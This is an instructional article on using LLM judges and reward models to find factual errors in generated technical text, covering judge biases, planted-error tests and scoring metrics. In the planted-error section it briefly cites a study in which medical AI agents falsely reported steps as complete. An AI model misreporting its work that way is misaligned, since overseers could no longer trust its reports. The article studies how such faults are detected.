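# Using LLM judges and multi-attribute reward models to check generated technical text for factual errors

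## What a critique loop for technical text consists of

A critique loop is a procedure for improving text written by a language model. Language models write fluently about technical subjects but get some of the facts wrong. A second model, the judge, lists the faults in a draft, and a model then rewrites the draft using that list. Many loops add a reward model, which scores the quality of the text. The cycle can run once or several times, and it is much cheaper than paying an expert to read every page.

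A critique loop for technical text is worth running only if it reduces the number of false statements in the text. Most of the feedback in such a loop is opinion, in the form of scores, verdicts and complaints. A rising score is weak evidence of fewer false statements, because all of this feedback can become more favorable while a wrong figure stays in the text.

### The parts and what passes between them

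The generator takes a request, sometimes with source documents attached, and returns a draft.

The judge takes the draft and some instructions. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the judge's work as a function:

$$(\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) = E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R})$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the text under review, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the criteria. $\mathcal{T}$ is the type of judging, such as pointwise (score one text alone) or pairwise (pick the better of two). $\mathcal{R}$ is reference material, such as an answer already accepted as correct. The outputs are a verdict or score $\mathcal{Y}$, an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ and suggestions for improvement $\mathcal{F}$. The explanation and suggestions together form the critique, the written list of faults.

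The references $\mathcal{R}$ are optional in this scheme, but they are important for factual checking. Without them, a judge has only what it retained from training, and its critique may rest on the same false information that produced the error in the draft.

The reward model takes the request and the draft and scores the draft, having been trained on ratings of earlier responses. A multi-attribute reward model gives a separate score for each attribute. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides training data for five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each rated from 0 to 4. A correctness score of 2 can help to choose between two drafts, but it does not show a reviser which sentence to fix.

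The reviser takes the request, the draft and the critique and returns a new draft. It is often the generator again under a different prompt. In the version that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out, a single model $\mathcal{M}$ drafts, criticises and revises, and each revision starts from the whole history:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

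The sign $\|$ means "followed by", $p_{\text{refine}}$ is the instruction to revise, $x$ is the request, and $y_t$ and $fb_t$ are the draft and the critique of round $t$. Including the model's earlier mistakes in its input is meant to keep it from repeating them.

The last component is the stopping rule, which Madaan and colleagues write as $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in their work, or when the critique contains a signal that nothing remains to fix. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the phrase "No modification needed" as an example of a yes/no verdict driving such a loop. Because this signal comes from the judge, if the judge misses an error, the loop stops and the text is released with the error and a critique that lists no errors.

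### A five-claim draft on TCP

TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, is a basic internet protocol that splits a stream of data into segments, sends them across the network and reassembles the stream at the other end. Its rules are in RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), the numbered documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Suppose a generator writes a five-sentence description of TCP. Each sentence makes one claim, a statement that someone can check on its own.

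| | Claim in the draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The specification of TCP is RFC 793. | False: it is now RFC 9293 |
| 2 | The TCP header is at least 20 bytes long. | True |
| 3 | The unscaled window is at most 32,767 bytes. | False: 65,535 bytes |
| 4 | Data reach the application in order. | True |
| 5 | The checksum is optional over IPv4. | False: that holds for UDP |

The first claim was true for about four decades. *Transmission Control Protocol* (Postel, 1981) was published as RFC 793, and several later documents amended it. *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (Eddy, 2022), published as RFC 9293, incorporated the amendments and made RFC 793 obsolete. The RFC Editor's status page for RFC 793 shows "Obsoleted by: RFC 9293" but also still shows the label "Internet Standard", so a checker who stops at the label will pass the claim.

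The evidence for the minimum header length is Eddy's diagram, which shows the fixed part of the header as five rows of 32 bits, or 160 bits (20 bytes). The Data Offset field gives the header's length in 32-bit words, and options appear only when that number exceeds five. The claim needs the words "at least" because Data Offset has four bits and can reach 15, which allows a header of up to 60 bytes. A draft stating that the header *is* 20 bytes long would be wrong.

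The window is the number of bytes a receiver will currently accept, and the sender learns it from a 16-bit field whose largest value is $2^{16} - 1 = 65{,}535$. The draft gives $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$, which would be the maximum if one of the sixteen bits were a sign bit. Eddy explicitly requires implementations to treat the field as unsigned, because otherwise large windows will look negative and TCP will not work. Even with the right number, the claim would be false without the word "unscaled", because *TCP Extensions for High Performance* (Borman, Braden and colleagues, 2014) defines an option that multiplies the value in the field and allows windows of up to about a gigabyte.

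Eddy describes TCP's service to applications as "reliable, in-order, byte-stream". Segments may arrive at the receiving machine out of order, but the application gets the data in order. A judge that confuses the arrival of segments with delivery to the application will mark a true sentence as an error.

The fifth claim is true of UDP, a simpler protocol that does not guarantee delivery, but not of TCP. A UDP sender may omit the checksum, and *User Datagram Protocol* (Postel, 1980) specifies that an all-zero checksum means the sender computed none. For TCP, Eddy writes that the checksum "is never optional"; the sender must generate it and the receiver must check it. Such errors are difficult for a judge because nearly every word of the sentence occurs in some true sentence about networking.

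The two true claims have a job in the example. A judge that rejected all five sentences would find every error and be useless.

### Factuality, faithfulness, completeness and style

A claim is factual if it is true, and faithful if the source document supplied with the task supports it. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) similarly divides language model errors into text that misrepresents its input and text that conflicts with real-world knowledge. When the source is wrong or out of date, a claim can be faithful without being factual, or factual without being faithful. If the judge's only source is RFC 793, claim 1 is faithful but false. The sentence "RFC 9293 replaced RFC 793" is true but not faithful, because a document from 1981 could not support it.

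*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history behind much of the confusion over the word "hallucination". Researchers on machine translation first used it for output that was disconnected from the input sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source did not support, even if it was true. The word later came to cover false statements in general. If a source text gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, the answer is wrong by the summarisation standard but correct by the general one.

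Their remedy is to require that every evaluation specify what it measures against. They define a reference world $W$, which can be a document, a database or the record of real events, and a conflict policy $P$, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ then labels each claim $c$ in the answer to a request $x$ as true, false or unknown. A text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For the TCP draft, $W$ would be the RFC series, and $P$ would be the rule that a later document overrides one it makes obsolete. Without $P$, a judge given both RFC 793 and RFC 9293 has no stated basis for preferring either. The "unknown" label is also useful because a judge limited to true or false has to guess about claims its sources do not cover.

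Completeness is separate from accuracy. If claims 1, 3 and 5 are deleted, every remaining sentence is true, but the reader no longer learns where the specification is or how large the window can be. A reviser under pressure to remove errors can always delete claims instead of correcting them. The "correctness" score in reward models combines accuracy and completeness, because Wang and colleagues define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors. A low score may mean a false claim or a missing one, and a cut that makes the text more accurate could lower the score.

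Style covers fluency, order, tone and length. Li and colleagues list linguistic quality, content accuracy and completeness as separate criteria for a judge. The TCP draft illustrates why they should be separate, since its false sentences are as short and clear as its true ones.

### Why technical text is hard to check

A small slip often leaves the meaning of ordinary prose intact, but in a protocol description, changing one bit can turn 65,535 into 32,767, and both numbers look plausible. Even a good source can be inconsistent. Borman and colleagues give the largest unscaled window as $2^{16}$ (65,536) bytes in their introduction and as $2^{16} - 1$ in their calculations. The second value is correct, but a judge that checked the draft against the first passage it found would rely on the introduction and wrongly change 65,535 to 65,536.

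Some evidence suggests that current models are poor at locating the incorrect words in a text. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examined published corrections of newspaper articles, found that mistakes in units were among the characteristic types, and built test cases with errors of those types. GPT-5.4 reached a word-level F1 of 52% in marking the false passages. F1 combines the share of wrong words that the model marked with the share of its marks that were right, and a perfect score is 100%. Newspapers differ from protocol manuals, so the figure is only a rough guide to performance on manuals, but wrong units and numbers occur in both.

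The text of a standard does not settle some claims, in part because standards can contradict themselves. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from RFC 793. In its state diagram, a machine at one stage of opening a connection answers a SYN message with an ACK alone, but in an example nine pages later it answers with SYN and ACK together. The example was right, and the diagram was corrected in 1989, eight years after publication. Until then, a draft could match the diagram and still be wrong. The paper adds that standards bodies leave some points vague on purpose, to give implementers room, and that engineers update reference implementations more often than the documents.

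Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, directly tested the hazard in claim 1, that a cited document has been replaced. For each of 48 RFCs that a later RFC had replaced, they wrote an answer that cited the old one. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence that announced the replacement. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and the small open model Gemma 4 26B 31. The judges also raised false alarms on 6 to 9 of 48 older documents that a newer one had amended but left in force.

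So the stronger judges can often infer from the documents that one has replaced another. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the links from a record of replacements and gave the judges a line from it, as a real system might. For the 24 errors whose link was missing, the line listed the old document as still in force. Gemini caught only 1 of these errors, down from 23, and GPT-5.5 caught 9, also down from 23, even though both judges still had both documents. With a correct record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have done as well. The drop is worrying for builders because records are normally incomplete.

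### Where the parts came from

Researchers published the main components in four papers in 2022 and 2023, for other purposes. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was meant as a general way for a model to solve tasks by mixing reasoning with actions such as searching. It is the closest of the four papers to fact checking, because one of its tests was FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia. ReAct labelled 60.9% of the claims correctly, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without search. Its other three tests were question answering, a text-based game and shopping on a simulated website.

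Self-Refine followed in March 2023. Madaan and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, including dialogue, making code faster, generating acronyms and reversing the sentiment of a review. None of the tasks was fact checking. The closest was school mathematics, where the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points, which they attributed to the model's inability to tell whether an answer contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback on those problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

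*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of judging with a language model and was the first to study it systematically. The goal was a cheap substitute for asking people which chatbot's answers they prefer. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to coding, and GPT-4's choices agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That figure measures agreement about which answer people prefer, not whether the answer is correct. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, and in at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately.

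The same study described three biases that most later work starts from. Position bias is a change in the judge's verdict when the two answers swap places. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers more than their quality justifies. Self-preference, which they call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, though they had too little data to establish it.

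HelpSteer was also motivated in part by the worry that models trained only on preferences learn to equate length with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore had about 200 people rate some 37,000 responses on each attribute separately. The raters passed an English assessment and a trial on 35 sample responses. That is reasonable preparation for the project's aim, a more helpful chatbot, but rather little for catching technical errors such as a window size that is off by one bit.

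## Write the judge's instructions and test them on planted errors

Whoever sets up a judge has to decide whether it reads one draft or two, gives a true/false verdict or a score, gives its reasons before or after the verdict, and checks one criterion per call or the whole list. These choices change which errors the judge reports and how often it flags true sentences as errors, but they don't give it any new knowledge of the subject. Most published results measure something other than factual accuracy, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The instructions therefore need to be tested on text whose errors are already known.

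### One draft or two

Pairwise judging has a better record than rubric scoring for ranking systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured reliability with a coefficient that reaches 1 when real differences between systems explain all the variation in the results. A single judge that compared answers in both orders could reach 0.986, given enough questions. A single judge that scored answers one at a time against a rubric had a ceiling between 0.600 and 0.798, regardless of the number of questions.

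Individual comparisons are much less reliable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that features irrelevant to quality flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of answers almost identically, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. When forced to choose, the same judges picked winners, but often picked the other answer on a repeat. Judges can still produce good rankings because averaging over many questions cancels the noise in single verdicts. A critique loop acts on a single verdict, so the noise isn't averaged out.

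Pairwise judging can also miss errors that both drafts share. If two drafts about TCP both wrongly give the largest unscaled window as 32,767 bytes, a judge can rightly prefer the draft with fewer other mistakes and never mention the window. Pointwise judging is the better default for finding errors, and pairwise judging is more useful later, for choosing between finished drafts.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs often give conflicting results. For *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 pairs of answers to general chatbot questions and had each judge do both. They counted a conflict when the lower-scored answer won or tied the comparison, or when the judge preferred one of two answers it had scored equally. With ordinary 1-to-5 scores, the two methods conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the small Llama-3.2-3B.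 The comparisons also conflicted with one another. A judge might prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

Some of this comes from the coarseness of the scale. A judge that prints "4" may have been torn between 4 and 3 or between 4 and 5, and the printed number hides the difference. The remedy in *TrustJudge* is to have the judge score on a 100-point scale and to take the average over all the scores it might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

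$$S = \sum_{s} s \cdot P(s \mid R)$$

Here $R$ is the response and $P(s \mid R)$ is the judge's probability for score $s$; a final step converts the result back to the original scale. On a five-point scale, a judge with 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 would give 3.6, and one with 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 would give 4.4. The method cut conflicts to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o. It needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not offer. A low conflict rate is also weak evidence that the scores reflect factual accuracy, since a judge that scored every draft by its word count would have no conflicts.

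### A true/false verdict or a rating

The most thorough test of the remaining choices comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric of criteria $c_k$ and weights $w_k$. The judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and a formula turned the verdicts $z_k$ into one reward:

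$$r(x, o) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the verdict is "true" and 0 otherwise, and a criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. The judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Their rewards were used to train two small models by reinforcement learning, so each choice has two results, the trained models' later scores and how often the judge's verdicts matched "gold" labels.

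Three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, set those gold labels by majority vote. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with stronger models, and no person checked the verdicts against a textbook. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained models, and it is a larger model from the same family as one of the two judges.

| Change to the instructions | Trained models' scores | Accuracy against gold labels |
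|---|---|---|
| 0–10 rating instead of true/false | Higher in 10 of 16 comparisons | Mostly higher with the small judge, lower with the larger one |
| Verdict before critique | Best of three options in 12 of 16 | Best of three options in 5 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | Higher in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 |

Ratings helped training because they produce fewer tied rewards, a benefit that does not carry over to fact checking. The training method samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. Ratings did not make judgments consistently more accurate, and with GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell in all four settings.

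Even that comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues scored ratings more leniently than true/false verdicts. A verdict was either right or wrong, but a rating one point away from the reference still earned 0.9 of a full match. Their finding that ratings were more repeatable has the same weakness, since a change from 6 to 7 lowers the repeatability score only a tenth as much as a change from true to false.

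For individual claims, a verdict of true, false or "cannot tell" is more useful than a numerical score. A claim about the size of a header field, for example, is either right or wrong, and a reviser can't act on "7 out of 10".

When a builder does want a score, the way it is calculated matters a lot, as *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* shows. In this study by Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, a model wrote daily oil-drilling reports from sensor data, and judges compared its sentences with reference sentences. One generated sentence reads like a drilling report but gets nearly every number wrong. It describes a 12½-inch hole between 6,250 and 6,350 feet, while the reference describes work with a 12¼-inch assembly between 6,213 and 6,401 feet.

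*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compares three scoring schemes. In the first, the judge gave a single score with minimal instructions. In the second, it scored eight weighted criteria and calculated the total itself. In the third, which the paper recommends, the judge scored the criteria and an external program calculated the total. The other main finding is that only judges of about 70 billion parameters or more kept track of the numbers and technical terms. Smaller judges missed them even with a detailed rubric, which amplified their noise by locking in mistakes on each criterion. According to the abstract, prompt and aggregation choices caused large shifts in reliability even among the larger judges.

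Half of the score in that rubric depended on whether the main operation matched, and "other details" counted for 6.25%. A sentence could therefore name the right operation, get its other details wrong and still receive half the marks. Those weights may be sensible for measuring similarity, but in a check of technical text, a false claim should appear in the critique whatever the total score.

### Reasons before or after, and how many criteria per call

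In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, judges that gave their verdict before their critique produced the best training results in 12 of 16 settings. Judges that wrote the critique first and judges that wrote no critique were best in three each, counting a tie. The advantage of giving the verdict first was strongest with the small judge. The researchers tentatively suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then reach a verdict to match it.

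That result is real but modest. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. When the team repeated the experiment with a larger model in training, verdict-first beat critique-first on three of four test sets but scored clearly lower on the fourth (0.498 against 0.533). The order may also matter less for a judge that reasons at length before it writes anything, since its reasoning comes first in either format.

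Verdict-first judges were more lenient than critique-first judges. They recognised more of the criteria that a response had met and fewer of those it had failed. This is the more worrying detail for fact checking, because a lenient judge misses more errors.

Batching all the criteria into one call saves money, but it made the small judge more lenient. Its rate of "true" verdicts rose at every position in the list, especially the early and middle ones. The larger judge changed much less. Batching is probably acceptable with a strong judge and a short list, but with a small judge the savings aren't worth the added leniency.

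A long mixed list can also make the scores for different criteria nearly redundant. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied judges that scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in one pass and then gave an overall verdict. The rankings on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so the correctness score added little information to the style score. The criterion scores also explained the overall verdict poorly, leaving from 26% (GPT-4o-mini) to about 90% (DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning) of its variance unexplained. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw numbers a great deal but not the ranking of models, so separate calls alone may not solve the problem. It is safer to leave style out of the judge's instructions altogether.

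Judges tend to accept wrong answers even without these effects. *SLMJury* (2026) found that, for its three best small judges, about 60–65% of mistakes were acceptances of a wrong answer. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short science answers and checklists of points that each answer might contain. Where a point was missing, the answer often had a sentence on a related topic in its place. The judge credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, an imbalance that its overall error rate of 4.7% does not show.

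The instructions can push the other way by stating what to do in doubtful cases. To measure how easily verdicts shift, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence telling the judge to count a requirement as met only when the response shows it directly, and to treat indirect or ambiguous support as a failure. The same sentence can serve as a setting for strictness. For the TCP draft, an instruction along these lines would follow from the evidence so far:

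> Here is one claim and the paragraph it comes from. Decide whether the claim, exactly as worded, is true, is false or cannot be settled from the material supplied. Give the verdict first. If it is false, copy the wrong words, write what they should be and name the passage that shows the error. If the support is indirect, do not answer "true". Ignore style, length and anything the claim leaves out.

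This wording may not work with every judge, so a builder should compare two or three versions on the same test.

### How to plant the errors

Waiting for real errors is a slow way to test a judge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives these reasons for planting errors instead: natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, they vary between models, and people have to find and label them at some expense. When an error is planted, the tester knows exactly which words are wrong.

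The procedure starts from text that someone has checked against its sources. The tester changes one thing at a time and records the type of change. Types matter because a single average can hide a complete failure on one of them. For text about TCP they might include these:

| Type | True sentence | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The unscaled window is at most 65,535 bytes. | … at most 65,353 bytes. |
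| Unit | The TCP header is at least 20 bytes long. | … at least 20 bits long. |
| Lost qualifier | The TCP header is at least 20 bytes long. | The TCP header is 20 bytes long. |
| Neighbouring concept | A UDP sender may omit the checksum over IPv4. | A TCP sender may omit … |
| Reversal | Software must treat the window as unsigned. | … as signed. |
| Outdated source | RFC 9293 specifies TCP. | RFC 793 specifies TCP. |

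Real errors are the best guide to what mix of errors to plant. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 newspaper corrections and found 121 wrong words or names, 79 wrong numbers, dates or units, and 30 errors that required rewriting a phrase. A test built only from swapped numbers would not cover most of the errors they found.

Checkers can differ sharply in which types of error they catch. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of medical AI agents. Language model judges caught 99% of swapped units, while a rule-based program caught 30%. The program caught 100% of the steps that the agent falsely reported as complete, while the judges caught 80%. A majority of judges caught 87% of all the faults, the program 71%, and the two together 97%.

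Omissions need a separate test because a judge that checks claims one by one checks only claims that are in the text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the best configurations found only 25% to 37% of planted omissions.

Every planted error needs a control, the same passage without the error, to expose a judge that flags everything. In a test that planted out-of-date clauses, Shah and colleagues subtracted the false-alarm rate on matched correct answers from the catch rate, so such a judge scores zero at best. The control should also go through the same rewriting as the altered version, so the judge cannot recognise planted errors by their style.

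Control answers, which lack the planted error, may contain other errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that had either adopted or avoided a particular false claim. The judges flagged many answers that had avoided it. When people reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms, they found 22 genuine errors of another kind, two labelling mistakes and one unclear case, so none was clearly a false alarm. A builder who skips this review may reject a good judge for correctly flagging errors.

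Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, automated most of this work in the TruthEval project. They had a language model paraphrase the known answers to 100 questions, which gave a correct version of each, A0. A program then marked the dates, names, quantities and modifiers, left out any that overlapped with the question, and had a model rank the rest by importance. A model then changed the selected facts in four steps, from A1, with a few errors, to A4, with most of its facts altered. A good checker should give each version a lower score than the one before.

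The team compared six judges, which rated factuality directly, with pipelines that split an answer into claims and checked each against the correct answer. They used Kendall's tau, which measures whether the scores fall in the right order; −1 is perfect here. The judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 and the pipelines from −0.94 to −0.96. In the fairest comparison, which used the same model in both roles, Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 as the claim splitter in a pipeline, where a separate small model decided whether the correct answer supported each claim. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a plain-language account of the project, Gatti Pinheiro singles out Prometheus-v2, a model trained for judging, whose scores hardly changed as the errors accumulated.

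This supports checking claims one at a time, but the test suits a method that counts claims, because each step from A0 to A4 changes more facts. The test also measures whether scores fall as errors pile up, and a judge's scores could fall even if it missed many individual errors. The judges were open models of at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the current best.

### How to count the results

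A judge should get credit for a catch only if it identifies the planted error. *FLAWS* (2025), which inserts errors into scientific papers, used a language model to decide whether any passage the judge flagged matched the inserted error, and one match counted as success. That rule is fair for measuring recall, but a judge can score well by flagging many passages, so false alarms on correct text should be counted too.

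Suppose a test has 100 claims, of which 20 are false. The judge flags 15 of the false claims and 16 of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True claims | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Four figures come out of this table:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{15}{15 + 16} \approx 0.48$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{15}{20} + \frac{64}{80}\right) = 0.775 \qquad \text{raw accuracy} = \frac{15 + 64}{100} = 0.79$$

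A judge that flags nothing gets all 80 true claims right, so its raw accuracy is 0.80, higher than that of the judge that found three quarters of the errors. But its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. A judge that flags everything also has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

F1 does not solve the problem, because it depends on which class the tester treats as the target. The working judge gets 0.59 and the silent one 0 when false claims are the target, but the silent judge scores higher, 0.89 to 0.86, when true claims are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing a judge because it avoids both problems. Balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of an older statistic, Youden's J, which is the share of false claims flagged minus the share of true claims flagged. For the working judge, J is $0.75 - 0.20 = 0.55$.

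Balanced accuracy can still mislead a builder about the quality of the critique that reaches the reviser. If the same judge, with the same rates, checks 1,000 claims of which 20 are false, it again catches 15 but also flags 196 true claims, so its precision falls to 7%. More than nine in ten of its complaints would be about correct claims, which the reviser might then change. Test sets usually hold a far higher share of errors than real drafts do, so precision is nearly always higher on the test than in use. A builder should recalculate it for the error rate expected in practice.

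Small tests also give imprecise estimates of recall. If a judge catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the result is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so a difference of two or three catches between two prompts is weak evidence that one is better. A useful minimum is closer to 20 errors of each type than 20 in total.

### Why planted errors can be easier to catch

The strongest evidence comes from the newspaper study. Iwamoto and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's word-level F1 was 52% on planted errors but 17% on 147 real errors from published corrections. Its sentence-level F1 fell from 44% to 11%. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, since a published error has already got past a reporter and an editor. The model also had no sources to consult in either test. Still, a builder who had seen only the planted result would have overestimated the checker's word-level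 F1 on real errors by a factor of three.

The drop is smaller in medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same judge scored 0.939 on constructed errors and 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated. On real notes from vendors, the omission detection rate and the false alarm rate both rose steeply, so a threshold tuned on the test set was wrong for actual use.

The text around a planted error often reveals it. In the example that Gharsallah and colleagues give, the lightly altered answer moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776. But the same sentence still calls the holiday the Fourth of July, and the end of the passage still puts the vote two days earlier, on July 2. A judge can detect the contradiction without knowing any history. GPT-5.4 also did best in the newspaper test on errors that the surrounding text revealed, and much worse on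 those that required knowledge of the world. It was also relatively good at catching wrong units and misplaced digits, which tend to produce absurd values.

When a model writes a false claim because it learned something wrong, it usually makes the rest of the paragraph consistent with that claim. If a generator treats the window field as signed, it may give 32,767 bytes as the maximum and then use that number in a calculation. A tester can imitate this when planting an error by changing every sentence that depends on the altered fact.

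Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. Iwamoto and colleagues used a language model to remove replacements that meant the same as the original, which eliminated about 20% of the generated data. A manual check still found 30 cases with no factual error, and 75 more in which the altered word or awkward grammar revealed the error. Cases with no error make a judge look worse than it is, while easily spotted errors make it look better.

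*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for hallucination detectors, warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. It also describes a compromise, which is to use the model's own errors but create conditions that produce more of them, for example by withholding the context needed to answer. For technical text, this could mean having the generator describe a protocol without access to the standard and paying an expert to mark the errors. Such a sample will contain too many errors caused by missing information to represent normal drafts, but they are errors that a model actually makes. Planted errors are best for comparing prompts and finding which types of error a judge misses, but estimating how many errors it will miss in real use requires some natural ones.

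### Agreement with people or other judges

Many evaluations report how often a judge agrees with human raters instead of testing it on known errors. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the raters checked the facts. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people who only chose the answer they preferred. A rater who has never read a TCP specification may well prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong window size.

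Even careful raters can disagree about planted errors. Gharsallah and colleagues asked two evaluators to compare their automatic alterations with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. The evaluators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.113 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly rated both versions as acceptable, so the low score is partly a sign that the versions were hard to tell apart. Still, a judge's agreement with either evaluator would have been a poor measure of the judge's accuracy.

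Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence. Two judges that flag nothing agree on every claim. Three judges trained on the same outdated web pages will all accept RFC 793 as the current TCP specification, and a majority vote will make their error the gold label. The labels that Zhang and colleagues used carry this risk, because a weaker judge lost marks for being right wherever the three stronger models shared a mistake.

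Statistics that need no labels have the same limit. Zhu computed a standard reliability coefficient for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and got 0.5223. The coefficient for the correct verdicts was 0.5231, so it reflected the set of answers and almost nothing about the judge. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality.

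Each label in a factual test should be based on a source and record the passage that shows the claim is true or false. When an expert and a judge disagree, someone can then check the passage, which they couldn't do if the label recorded only votes. Human experts are still essential for finding these passages and deciding what vague sentences mean.

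## Decide what the judge is shown

Like the test labels, the judge's verdicts need source passages, because without them the judge can rely only on what it learned in training. Sources help a great deal on average, but an irrelevant source, a sample answer or an incomplete record can make the verdicts worse than they would be with no evidence.

### What a judge can find in the text alone

A judge can detect some errors because they contradict other parts of the draft. But a false claim such as the 32,767-byte window can be consistent with everything around it, so the judge needs the specification, or a memory of it, to recognize the error.

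*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the errors. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. The reply looks suitably cautious, and a judge shown only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it cited one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

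Checking the text for internal contradictions does not make up for missing sources. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to a judge without sources, false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the judge also found fewer of the marked errors, 30% instead of 65%. The errors contradicted the sources but not the rest of the answer.

Without sources, a lot depends on whether the judge knows the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each answer, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the models then judged the same answers. Each judge had also answered the questions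 itself, so the team could separate the questions that judge had got right from those it had got wrong.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when the judge graded one answer at a time. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Expert reference, judge had answered correctly | Expert reference, judge had answered wrongly |
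|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

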